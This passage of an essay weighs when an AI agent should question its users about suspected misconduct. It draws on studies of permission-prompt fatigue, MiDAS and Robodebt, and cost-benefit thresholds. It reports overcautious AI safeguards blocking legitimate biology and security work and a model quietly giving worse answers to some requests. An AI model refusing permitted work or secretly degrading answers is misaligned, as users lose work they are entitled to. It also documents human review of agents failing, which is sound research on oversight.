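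But fatigue within a session can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work, and others may not have understood the commands. Shorter sessions would probably have raised the catch rate by only a few percentage points.

Anthropic also reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work. That figure is less damning than the 13.6%, because most commands are safe and even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. The increase could mean that users became less careful or that the agent became better at choosing commands.

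However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for its work. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and they involve choices that users have opinions about. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance. But the comparison does show that people who click through permission prompts still read some of what the agent sends them.

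Many users have found ways to avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had set up a rule that approved some shell commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. If an agent sends too many prompts, users may therefore remove the check entirely rather than just pay less attention to it.

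The tester study has two main limits. First, the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if the agent deleted it. Developers might be more careful with a project they had spent a year on, but they might also be in more of a hurry, and unlike the testers they wouldn't know that anyone was evaluating them, so it is hard to tell which way this biases the results. Second, Anthropic chose the commands and the comparison, and it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly because it was justifying a product change.

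Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier post. The automated check had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The 2026 results suggest that few people are that careful. A drop from 17% to 5% is also probably too large to be an artefact of the test environment, even if the exact figures would differ on real projects.

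### What developers report

Developers' own accounts are consistent with this, though they describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones.

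About 77% of them said they look more closely if the agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so if the request is unexpected. This selective attention is a sensible response to getting many requests that are mostly harmless, and it is closer to learned discounting than to habituation. It works only if people notice that a request is unusual, and most of Anthropic's testers seem not to have noticed.

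Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Someone who clicks "allow" 30 times may be tired or late for a deadline, so a system that learns from those clicks could approve things the person never wanted. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Humans had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

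Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The proportion ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote didn't seem to review actions more closely. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

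Knowing about the danger didn't help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. This suggests that telling people to pay attention is a poor remedy for alert fatigue, though it doesn't show that learning about risks makes people careless.

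Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, for example by deleting them or leaking passwords. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information, with some reports counted in both groups. For instance, even a well-rested user would probably approve a prompt to run a file called "setup.py", because it looks routine and doesn't show what the file contains.

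These numbers show that fatigue isn't the only reason people approve harmful actions, but they can't show how often review fails, because people rarely write a public report when a prompt works. Zhong and colleagues suggest keeping an agent's changes reversible, so that it has to interrupt the user only for sensitive access and a final review. They built a system that does this, and on 112 routine tasks it needed less from users while the agents succeeded just as often. Users would see fewer prompts, which would reduce both overload and habituation.

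### When the warning is about the reader

A drug alert warns a doctor about a danger to a patient, and a permission prompt warns a developer about a danger to their own files. Paying attention to either can prevent harm to someone the reader wants to protect. An agent's concern is about what the reader may have done. An honest manager already knows they didn't steal the money, so they don't need to study the message to find out, but a dishonest manager has a strong reason to study it, to see how much the agent has worked out.

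Fatigue could develop more slowly when an agent questions people's honesty, because most people find such a message harder to ignore than one about a software package, at least the first few times. A manager also can't dismiss the message if the agent is holding a payment until it gets a reply. But after answering 40 mistaken concerns, the manager would probably answer the next one without thinking about it, using whatever sentence got rid of the last one.

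That is an inference, because no study of drug alerts, security warnings or permission prompts measured how people respond to repeated questions about their own misconduct. The closest evidence comes from hospitals where software prompts doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert. The doctors are explaining their own decisions, but nobody is suggesting they acted dishonestly.

Clinicians' explanations for overriding alerts are often formulaic. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians chose "will monitor as recommended" from a menu for 43.9% of overrides and wrote their own explanation for only 3.6%. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a hospital in Medina gave the same phrase for a third of overrides, more often than any other reason.

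*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports a more extreme case from two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that a doctor decided to go ahead. Of the 13,461 reasons staff typed themselves, 68% were meaningless strings of letters such as "CCCC".

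O'Sullivan and colleagues note that stock reasons such as "will monitor" give little insight into alert fatigue, since doctors can choose the same words whether or not they have thought about the interaction. Many doctors who choose "will monitor" presumably do monitor the patient, and a menu encourages people to pick the nearest phrase.

The finance manager might develop the same fatigue. They might answer the agent's first concern with the board minutes and a paragraph about the contract, and its fortieth with "Approved, please process". That reply would usually be true. But suppose a colleague has used the manager's login to set up a fake supplier, and the agent asks the manager why they created the supplier and approved its first invoice within two minutes. An attentive manager would notice that they had done neither, but a tired one might reply "Approved, please process" and let the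 payment go out.

Stock replies from honest managers would also help a dishonest manager go unnoticed. A bare "Approved" would stand out if honest managers always sent a detailed explanation.

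## Which findings carry over to AI agents

The evidence from shops and policing could overstate how much an AI agent's question harms an innocent person, since the agent asks in private and can't arrest anyone. It could also understate the harm, since one AI model may work for thousands of companies and make the same mistake at all of them. We can start by checking whether the five features that made those encounters harmful are still present when the bookkeeping agent questions the finance manager.

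### The five features in a private exchange

An AI agent usually questions people in private. Its message appears only on the manager's screen, so the manager can answer before anyone else hears of the suspicion. Long had no such chance because B&M's other customers were present. But an agent that takes its instructions in a team chat may reply in the same chat, where the whole finance department can read its message about the manager's home address.

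The agent cannot detain anyone, but it has some power to exclude people, as when it holds the sixth payment until the manager explains. A finance manager can probably still pay the supplier through the bank's website. A junior employee who needs the agent to process $900 of travel expenses has no such alternative, so a hold on those expenses is closer to what happened to Rajah at Sainsbury's.

Repeated questioning could easily be worse with an AI agent. A shop guard might see a customer for ten minutes a week, whereas the agent reads every invoice. The manager could also suffer because the agent keeps too little information, while Choudhury suffered because the police kept his photograph. If the agent has no record of the board's approval, it will ask again about the seventh payment, and a new version of the agent may ask about all seven.

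Group stigma is hard to judge from a single message. Few people would take a question about a supplier's address as a judgement on a group. But if the agent asks more often about payments to certain countries, managers with family there will get more questions. Each manager sees only their own messages, so they can't tell whether others get the same treatment. Keeping the messages private protects them from onlookers, but it also means that only someone with access to many companies' records could find the pattern.

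An innocent manager can usually clear themselves much more easily, because they can send the agent the board's approval. Doing so is harder if the agent can't check what it receives. A manager who thinks the question was unfair has nobody obvious to complain to. The agent may apologise, but that won't stop it from asking the next honest manager the same question.

### What an AI agent adds

Copies of one model are more likely than human bookkeepers to make the same mistakes as each other. Suppose 10,000 companies each employ a human bookkeeper, and 1% of honest managers get a mistaken question in any month, for reasons that vary from one bookkeeper to the next. Each manager can expect a mistaken question about once every eight years. Now suppose all the companies use the same agent, which misreads any supplier based at a home address. The average might still be 100 mistaken questions a month,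 but the same 100 managers would get one every month.

The developer can correct a shared mistake everywhere at once, whereas a shop chain cannot retrain all its guards overnight. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and managers at 100 different companies may each assume that theirs is the only case.

The exchange may also leave a record that an employer can read. *Made with Fable 5.1*, a product announcement from Anthropic, describes a system in which business customers store their data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. This keeps the data private from Anthropic but not from the employer, which may matter more to an employee. The system is meant to detect misuse of the model, not to review an agent's suspicions about invoices, but an employer that holds the conversations could look through them for other reasons. A suspicion that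 the manager cleared up in March could then resurface in a November dispute over their job.

The manager may also wonder whether the agent has told anyone else. A wrongly accused shopper who leaves the shop knows the encounter is over, but a manager who has heard that some AI models report people on their own initiative could take a question about five payments as the start of a case. An honest person who thinks so may answer briefly and carefully, or ask a lawyer first, and both look evasive. It is an open question how common this fear is and how much a promise not to report would reduce it.

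### Michigan's MiDAS

Government fraud detection is the closest precedent for machines that ask innocent people to explain themselves. Around 2013, Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), software that looked for discrepancies in the records of people who had received unemployment benefits. Five of those people later sued the companies and officials behind it. Most of the details of the process below come from the summary of their allegations in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2018 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

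MiDAS took a person's total income for a quarter and spread it evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job. The software would credit them with $400 in every week. If they had truthfully reported earning nothing in the last nine weeks, they would appear to have hidden $400 a week.

The software then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire. One question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information to get benefits, and certain answers automatically led to a finding of fraud. The questionnaire did not explain why the software had flagged the person, so an honest person couldn't tell what needed correcting.

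People had ten days to reply. But MiDAS searched up to six years back and put the questionnaires in online accounts, which many people had stopped using when their benefits ended. If they didn't reply, the system classified them as having knowingly deceived the state. Justia's summary of a later appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), also reports that failing to return the questionnaire led to a fraud finding.

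The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 would owe $10,000. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Michigan Public (2015) interviewed an electrician, David Vela, who first learned of the accusation when he began losing a quarter of his pay each week. The agency had sent its finding to the wrong address two years earlier. Vela worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, to pay the bills. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, said she lost her home after the agency denied her benefits because of a false finding.

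Reports about MiDAS often give an error rate of 93%. That figure, which appears in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an early review of only some of the cases. The state published its final results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency reached its finding of fraud | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
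|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 false findings of fraud, or 70% of the cases reviewed. The review left out almost 5,000 cases that people had already taken through appeals. The state had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people by 2019, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

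In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS had correctly detected an overpayment but wrongly inferred that the person intended fraud. The bookkeeping agent could make the same mistake, because the five payments and the home address are real and only the inference from them is false. Findings were reversed less often in cases that went to an investigator, which suggests that a human check helps, though the software may have passed on different kinds of cases. More than four in ten findings in those cases were still wrong.

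MiDAS also shows how one fault can affect many people. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records that the Detroit Free Press obtained describe a major problem with importing data. As a result, the system often accused people without having all the information it needed. The bookkeeping agent similarly lacks the board's papers.

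### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, began in 2015 and tried to recover benefits that the government believed it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. It also relied on averaging earnings, over periods of up to a year. According to an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the official inquiry, this assumed stable earnings, which was especially unrealistic for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student who earned $13,000 over the summer and nothing during term would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight.

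The government wrote to people whose tax records didn't match the income they had declared, and asked them to confirm or correct the figures. If they didn't reply, it generally used their average income to calculate a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that some people could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The government had markers for vulnerable people who should have been exempt or received more help, but staff applied the markers inconsistently and many often lapsed. In some cases private debt collectors took over, and they had an incentive to mention every available means of enforcement.

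*Accountability and justice*, which argues for an inquiry into Robodebt, puts the total at A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Someone who received an unlawful debt notice may still have been overpaid, so these figures don't show how many people owed nothing. The notices didn't accuse anyone of fraud, but people can evidently feel accused by a letter about a debt calculation. The royal commission found that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted when releasing the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

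A shared mistake is easy to correct only if the people in charge want to correct it, and the Robodebt scheme took years to end. An appeals tribunal ruled against averaging several times, and *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. The government continued the scheme until November 2019.

Both schemes asked people about events that were often years old, so even an honest person might no longer have the payslips. Both also ruled against people who didn't reply. The bookkeeping agent can avoid the first problem by asking soon after a payment. It would recreate the second if its developer programmed it to report any manager who hadn't answered within ten days, because a manager on holiday would then look the same as a guilty one.

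The schemes are much weaker evidence about the harm of being questioned on its own. Someone who lost a quarter of their pay suffered mainly from the penalty, and neither the Michigan review nor the Robodebt figures separate that harm from the hurt of being suspected. A manager who can answer in five minutes, with no penalty for a late reply, should suffer far less.

### Whether suspicion from a machine hurts less

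Questions from a machine may hurt less, partly because nobody need think badly of the person being questioned. When the spouse smelled wine, the pain came from being doubted by someone who mattered. The finance manager may regard the agent as a program without access to the board's papers, and take its question no more personally than a bank's automatic check on a card payment. The manager also won't have awkward encounters with the agent at lunch afterward.

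Being questioned by an agent could also hurt more than being questioned by a colleague. A colleague who has worked with the manager for 20 years knows things about their character that aren't in the records, and may dismiss the suspicion before saying anything. The agent can't take into account honesty it has no record of. The manager may also take its question as a sign that the employer who installed it distrusts them. And if people think of software as impartial, they may find its suspicion harder to dismiss than a colleague's, which they can attribute to envy.

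Robodebt shows that people can feel like criminals when software does the calculation, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether they felt worse than they would have if a clerk had made the same mistake.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's slider experiment compared control by a person with control by an algorithm, and workers seemed to mind the algorithm's control less. But that control was only a work requirement, which is milder than a question about possible theft.

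The most relevant experiment would compare how hurt honest people feel when a machine or a human asks them the same suspicious question, but researchers do not seem to have run it. My guess is that the question hurts less from a machine if the person being questioned believes nobody else will see it, and that most of this difference disappears once a human might act on it.

### How people act on a machine's suspicion

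People are usually reluctant to call each other liars, and software can weaken that reluctance. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. They had people write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, then trained a program to tell the two apart. The program was right 67% of the time, correctly flagging 81% of the lies but wrongly flagging 47% of the true statements.

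Another 2,040 people then acted as judges. Each read one statement and decided whether to accuse its author of lying. The judges knew that half the statements were lies, earned £0.50 for a correct decision, and knew that an accusation could cost the author a bonus. One group had no help from the program, one automatically saw its verdict, and one could buy the verdict for £0.05. Each group had 510 judges, and the published percentages convert to these numbers:

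| What the judges had | Accusations | Justified | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| The verdict, shown to everyone | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| The verdict, for a fee | 162 | 83 | 79 |

Without the program, only 19% of judges made an accusation, even though half the statements were lies. When every judge saw the program's verdict, this rose to 30%, and nearly all of the extra accusations were justified. When judges could choose to buy the verdict instead, 32% made an accusation, but a third of the extra accusations were false.

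About a third of the judges who could buy the program's verdict did so. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of these buyers made an accusation, compared with 40% of judges who had seen the same verdict without asking for it. A fourth group could request the verdict but never received it. Those who requested it were not significantly more likely to accuse than those who didn't, so the buyers probably weren't just more suspicious people. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the buyers may have been passing responsibility for the accusation to the program. The buyers may also have trusted the program, since people who thought it outperformed humans were more likely to ask for its verdict.

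The experiment tested accusers and did not measure how the suspected authors felt about losing the bonus. It is more useful for predicting how someone else will respond to reading the bookkeeping agent's concern. An auditor who comes across the concern by chance might ignore it, as many judges did. An auditor who asks the agent whether anyone in finance looks suspicious is more like a judge who paid for the verdict, and may well act on the answer.

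A favourable verdict had the opposite effect. When the program classified a statement as true, only 13% of judges who were shown the verdict automatically accused the author, as did 6% of those who had bought it. An agent that records its suspicion of an honest manager could therefore protect them by recording just as prominently that the approval was genuine.

### Legitimate users whom AI safeguards stop

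AI developers already stop large numbers of innocent people by mistake. They run classifiers, separate AI systems that detect signs of misuse, such as a request for help with hacking. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, requests that a classifier flagged as being about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to a less capable model, and users were told when this happened. Anthropic said it had set the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

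At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes real misuse, so it isn't a false-positive rate. But if misuse is rare, nearly all sessions are innocent, and the share of innocent sessions affected can't be much above 5% either. The rate for any one profession could be very different from the average. Classifiers may have intervened every day for a biologist and never for someone who uses the model to plan holidays.

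Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including many that were very likely harmless. An update in August reduced biology interventions by about 85%. In a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding agent by about 60%, partly by allowing people to search for software vulnerabilities. These changes show how quickly a developer can reduce a shared mistake. But Anthropic counts an intervention as a false positive only when the request falls outside the restricted topics. An honest drug developer whose work involves toxicology still gets the weaker model by design, and Anthropic doesn't count that as a mistake.

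OpenAI has published even less. It tells developers that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research and temporarily limit access, and that it expects this to affect only a small portion of traffic.

People who want fewer restrictions can apply to show that their work is legitimate. Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* must give details about themselves, describe their security work and, generally, let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. It has asked individual applicants for government photo ID and told them they might need to take a live selfie.

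Techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an engineer's account of meeting these rules. The engineer had asked Anthropic's coding agent to look for security problems in a product they were responsible for. It found one that could be fixed with a single line of code, but a safeguard stopped it from making the change. The engineer was mostly angry about the delay, the demand for a passport, and the thought that criminals would use a model without safeguards. The account hardly expresses any shame, quite unlike Long's account of being called a thief. This suggests that a private block from a machine may feel more like an obstacle than a disgrace, at least to a confident professional.

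A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon, so the wait can be short. Both writers chose to publish their experiences, so we can't tell from their accounts what usually happens.

Users seem to object more strongly to suspicion when it is hidden. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours of Fable 5's release, after readers of its 319-page safety document found that the model would quietly give worse answers to some requests about advanced AI development. Like Rite Aid's customers, users who don't know about the restriction can't challenge it. But some of the anger may have been about paying for a worse product.

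Identity checks can also introduce group stigma into a system that had none. A classifier can screen a request for code without the user's place of birth, but a passport shows it. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who said Anthropic suspended their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. But honest users who believe it was have a grievance that people stopped only for the content of a request do not.

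All of these cases involve blocks, and most classifiers, like permission prompts, react to the subject of a request. The bookkeeping agent suspects the manager because of the manager's own conduct, which is more personal. The safeguards are therefore better evidence about delay and the burden of proving oneself than about how much an accusation hurts.

### How well the findings transfer

The findings about onlookers carry over well to AI agents. People infer guilt from questions and angry replies, and they can do so as easily when reading a log as when watching an interview. The lie detector experiment also found that some people will act on a machine's suspicion when they would have hesitated to act on their own. The findings on interruptions and alert fatigue carry over well too, because much of that evidence already comes from people using software, and the tests of permission prompts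 come from people supervising AI agents.

The estimates of harm from police stops transfer poorly to questioning by an AI agent, such as a polite message about an invoice. Many of the people in those studies had been stopped repeatedly, and an officer could search or arrest them. The accounts from shops are only a little closer, since most of what Long and Rajah described happened in public and ended with a guard or manager sending them away. Both kinds of evidence are more relevant if an agent can lock someone out of their work or shares its suspicions with other people.

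Nobody has yet tested the situation in the bookkeeping example, where an agent privately asks the honest person it works for about their own conduct. A company could test this fairly cheaply by giving volunteers a set of accounts containing a legitimate payment that looks odd, and having either an AI agent or a named colleague ask about it in the same words. It would tell half of each group that their manager could read the exchange. It could then measure how angry people were, how long they took to get back to work, and how much they were willing to tell the questioner a week later.

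## How often an agent should raise a concern

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can question far more innocent people than guilty ones, because most people are innocent. Before it raises a concern, it has to weigh the good a question would do if the person is guilty against the harm if they are innocent.

### Why most people an agent questions are innocent

Suppose an AI agent carries out 100,000 tasks for many people, and 1 task in 1,000 involves misconduct. The agent flags 90% of the tasks that involve misconduct and 1% of the innocent ones (its false-positive rate). If it raises a concern about every task it flags, it will raise 90 concerns about misconduct and 999 about innocent tasks. Only 8.3% of the flagged tasks involve misconduct, a share called the positive predictive value.

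This share depends heavily on the base rate, even though the agent is equally accurate in every row below.

| Base rate | Real cases flagged | Innocent cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

In the last row, the agent questions about 111 innocent people for each guilty one.

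If an agent has a false-positive rate of 1%, an innocent person who gives it 20 tasks a week (1,040 a year) will have to answer a mistaken concern about ten times a year. A developer who counts errors per task may think that rate is low.

Catching more of the guilty hardly improves these figures. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, flagging every real case would raise the positive predictive value from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%, and the innocent person would get about one mistaken concern a year.

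### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the probability of misconduct, given the evidence the agent has. Let C be what the question costs an innocent person, including the hurt, the lost trust and the interruption. Let B be the benefit of asking a guilty one. On average, asking gains pB and costs (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile if pB > (1 − p)C. This rearranges to:

p > C / (B + C)

If questioning a guilty person does 99 times as much good as questioning an innocent person does harm, the agent should question anyone whose probability of guilt is above 1%.

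The benefit of asking is B = qH, where H is the harm at stake and q is the chance that the person heeds the question. Suppose H is 300 times C. If q is 0.17, B is 51C and the threshold is 1 in 52, or 1.9%. If q falls to 0.05, B is 15C and the threshold rises to 1 in 16, or 6.3%. An agent therefore needs stronger evidence before asking when people are less likely to heed its questions.

These values of q are only illustrations. They are the shares of dangerous commands that testers caught early and late in a session in Anthropic's test of permission prompts. The testers had nothing to hide, but a guilty finance manager would probably read a concern closely and then decide whether to lie. The real q for concerns could therefore be much higher or much lower.

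The ratio of H to C is also a judgement. If the harm at stake is the sixth payment of $9,800, using a ratio of 300 means valuing the innocent manager's trouble at about $33. With q at 0.17, someone who valued that trouble at $200 would get a threshold of 10.7%, more than five times the threshold at a ratio of 300.

C omits the damage that a needless question does to later ones, which should also be counted. If q falls from 0.17 to 0.05 over 50 needless questions, each one lowers it by about 0.0024. For a person who will later receive one genuine concern, the resulting loss is 0.0024 × 300C, or 0.72C. Adding this to C brings the total harm of a needless question to 1.72C and raises the threshold from 1.9% to 3.3%.

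Even when p is high enough, the agent should ask a question only if the answer could change what it does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that values a question by how much the answer is expected to improve the result of the task. A common alternative is to pick the question that reduces uncertainty the most, but its answer can be informative without helping with the task. If the bookkeeping agent asked why the manager's spouse had started a business, it might learn a lot about the couple, but it would need the board's approval whatever the manager said, so it should ask only for the approval.

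Even if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does, a question could frighten a guilty manager into stopping. But the question would then serve as a warning, and a reminder of the approval rule on every payment form would warn managers without singling anyone out.

### Ignoring, asking or acting

Software designers faced a milder version of this choice in the 1990s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a person had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask the person, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. It chose the option with the highest expected value, counting both the people who wanted the calendar and those who didn't.

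This gives two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted without asking above the upper one. Asking was best in the middle because a needless question usually annoys people less than an unwanted appointment, but people who want the appointment would rather have it made without being asked.

The bookkeeping agent can similarly pay, ask or refuse. Suppose refusing harms an innocent manager by 20C but, if the manager is guilty, prevents 60% of the harm from the misconduct, a benefit of 180C. If q is 0.17, asking and refusing are equally good when 51p − (1 − p) = 180p − 20(1 − p), which gives p = 12.8%.

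| Chance that the manager heeds a question | Pay | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Below 1.9% | 1.9% to 12.8% | Above 12.8% |
| 5% | Below 6.3% | 6.3% to 10.3% | Above 10.3% |

Alert fatigue narrows the range of suspicion in which asking is the best choice. The agent should allow some of the less suspicious payments it would otherwise have asked about, and refuse some of the more suspicious ones. If it holds a payment while it waits for an answer, it gets much of the benefit of refusing with less harm, and the range widens again.

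Horvitz's thresholds vary with the circumstances. LookOut's approach requires more confidence when somebody is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is worse then. LookOut also waited before offering help. Horvitz timed how long people read a message before opening the calendar, and found that they spent more time on longer messages, up to a point. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which concerns agents on long tasks, cites earlier evidence that the effect of an interruption depends on its timing.

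Other features of LookOut would work badly for raising concerns. Users could set its thresholds, and a dishonest manager would set them so high that the agent never asked. If nobody answered, LookOut displayed an apology and disappeared, but the agent can't release a suspicious payment just because the manager doesn't reply. LookOut was also designed to serve only its user's interests, but when an agent raises a concern, the company gets most of the benefit and the manager bears most of the burden.

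Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply similar reasoning to agents built on language models. They argue that earlier methods either rely on brittle confidence thresholds that need tuning for each task or ignore that some decisions have higher stakes than others. Their agent compares what it expects to gain from an answer with the effort of giving one. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules, and beat them by up to 1.36 points of utility where questions carried a high penalty. None of the tests included questions about anyone's honesty, and an insult is much harder to quantify than the effort of choosing a flight.

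### Looking for evidence first

An agent can often answer its own question by searching. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (2026) works out how long an agent that lacks some information should search before it asks a person. The agent only has to count its failed searches and ask once they reach a certain number, which rises with the cost of submitting a question. In one example the number rises slowly, from zero when the cost is 1.5 units or less to three when it is 8 and six when it is 60.

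When an agent suspects misconduct, a failed search for an innocent explanation is also evidence. Suppose the bookkeeping agent looks for a contract after flagging a payment. It finds one for 80% of honest payments and a forged one for 5% of dishonest payments. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, asking only when it finds no contract reduces mistaken concerns from 999 to about 200 and genuine ones from 90 to about 86. The positive predictive value rises from 8.3% to 30%.

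These searches intrude on people's privacy, and most of those people are innocent. They may never find out that the agent searched, so they can't object. In this example, sparing 799 innocent people a question is worth 799C. The forged contracts reduce that by about 230C when q is 0.17. Spread over 1,089 searches, the remainder is about half of C per search, so searching is worthwhile only if people mind it less than about half as much as they would mind the question. Looking through the shared contracts folder would easily meet that condition, but reading the manager's messages to their spouse would not, because most people would much rather answer a question about an invoice.

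### Ranking concerns and asking once

If an agent has several concerns, it should rank them by expected harm, which is the probability of misconduct multiplied by the harm at stake. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the $49,000 in supplier payments was fraudulent, and a 60% chance that someone padded a $30 taxi claim. The expected losses are $3,920 and $18. The agent should ask about the supplier payments, even though the manager is probably innocent. For the taxi claim, it may only need to ask for the receipt, without suggesting misconduct.

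*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies agents with an interruption budget, a cap on how many questions they may ask. The agent is also penalized for questions that demand a lot of the user or that it could have avoided. A language model scores how useful each answer is likely to be from 0 to 10, and the penalty for avoidable questions falls from 0.8 at a score of 2 to zero at a score of 10. This is a sensible way to discourage trivial questions, but a strict cap would be dangerous for serious ones, because an agent that used up its questions on taxi receipts by March could not raise a fraud it found in April.

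The agent can save minor discrepancies for a weekly list, so that the manager deals with them in one sitting. It should keep serious concerns off the list, because a tired manager might approve them along with everything else. It should also present the list as bookkeeping, because several suspicions in one message could look like a case against the manager, even if each would have seemed trivial by itself.

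The agent should ask only once about each matter. After the manager sends the board's approval, the agent should record which supplier, amount and dates it covers, and pass that record to any other agents that help with the accounts. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec tells the model to use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or revealing private information. The bookkeeping agent would overgeneralise if it treated approval of one contract as approval of every supplier at the manager's address. If the monthly fee jumps to $30,000 or the supplier changes its bank account, the agent has a new matter to ask about.

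### Settling limits in advance

A company can avoid many concerns by deciding beforehand what its agent may do. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec required the model and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy" that set out which sub-goals the model could pursue, what it could spend or access, and when it had to stop for clarification or approval. The model had to stay within this scope even if stepping outside it seemed to be in the user's interest. If it needed more freedom, it had to ask. Every scope had a time limit, after which the model had to stop until somebody confirmed a new one.

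In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The model proposes flights, a hotel near the meetings, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether to go ahead. One reply then covers several bookings, which is supposed to prevent alert fatigue. But OpenAI warned that if the scope of each approval is too narrow, the model will keep asking about trivial actions, which "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

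The company could require the bookkeeping agent to get a document from the company secretary showing the board's approval before first paying any supplier that shares an address or bank account with an employee. The agent would then ask when the first invoice arrived, instead of after five payments had made the manager look guilty. It would make the same request of everyone with such a supplier, so it would accuse nobody. The company should set this rule rather than leave it to the manager, because a dishonest manager would set a lenient one.

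Agents on the market already rely on limits of this kind. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 of them and found that 16 let people set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open, and 15 ask for approval while they work. A clear boundary is easy to enforce because software can instantly check whether a file is in a permitted folder, whereas judging whether the agent needs the file for its task requires guesswork.

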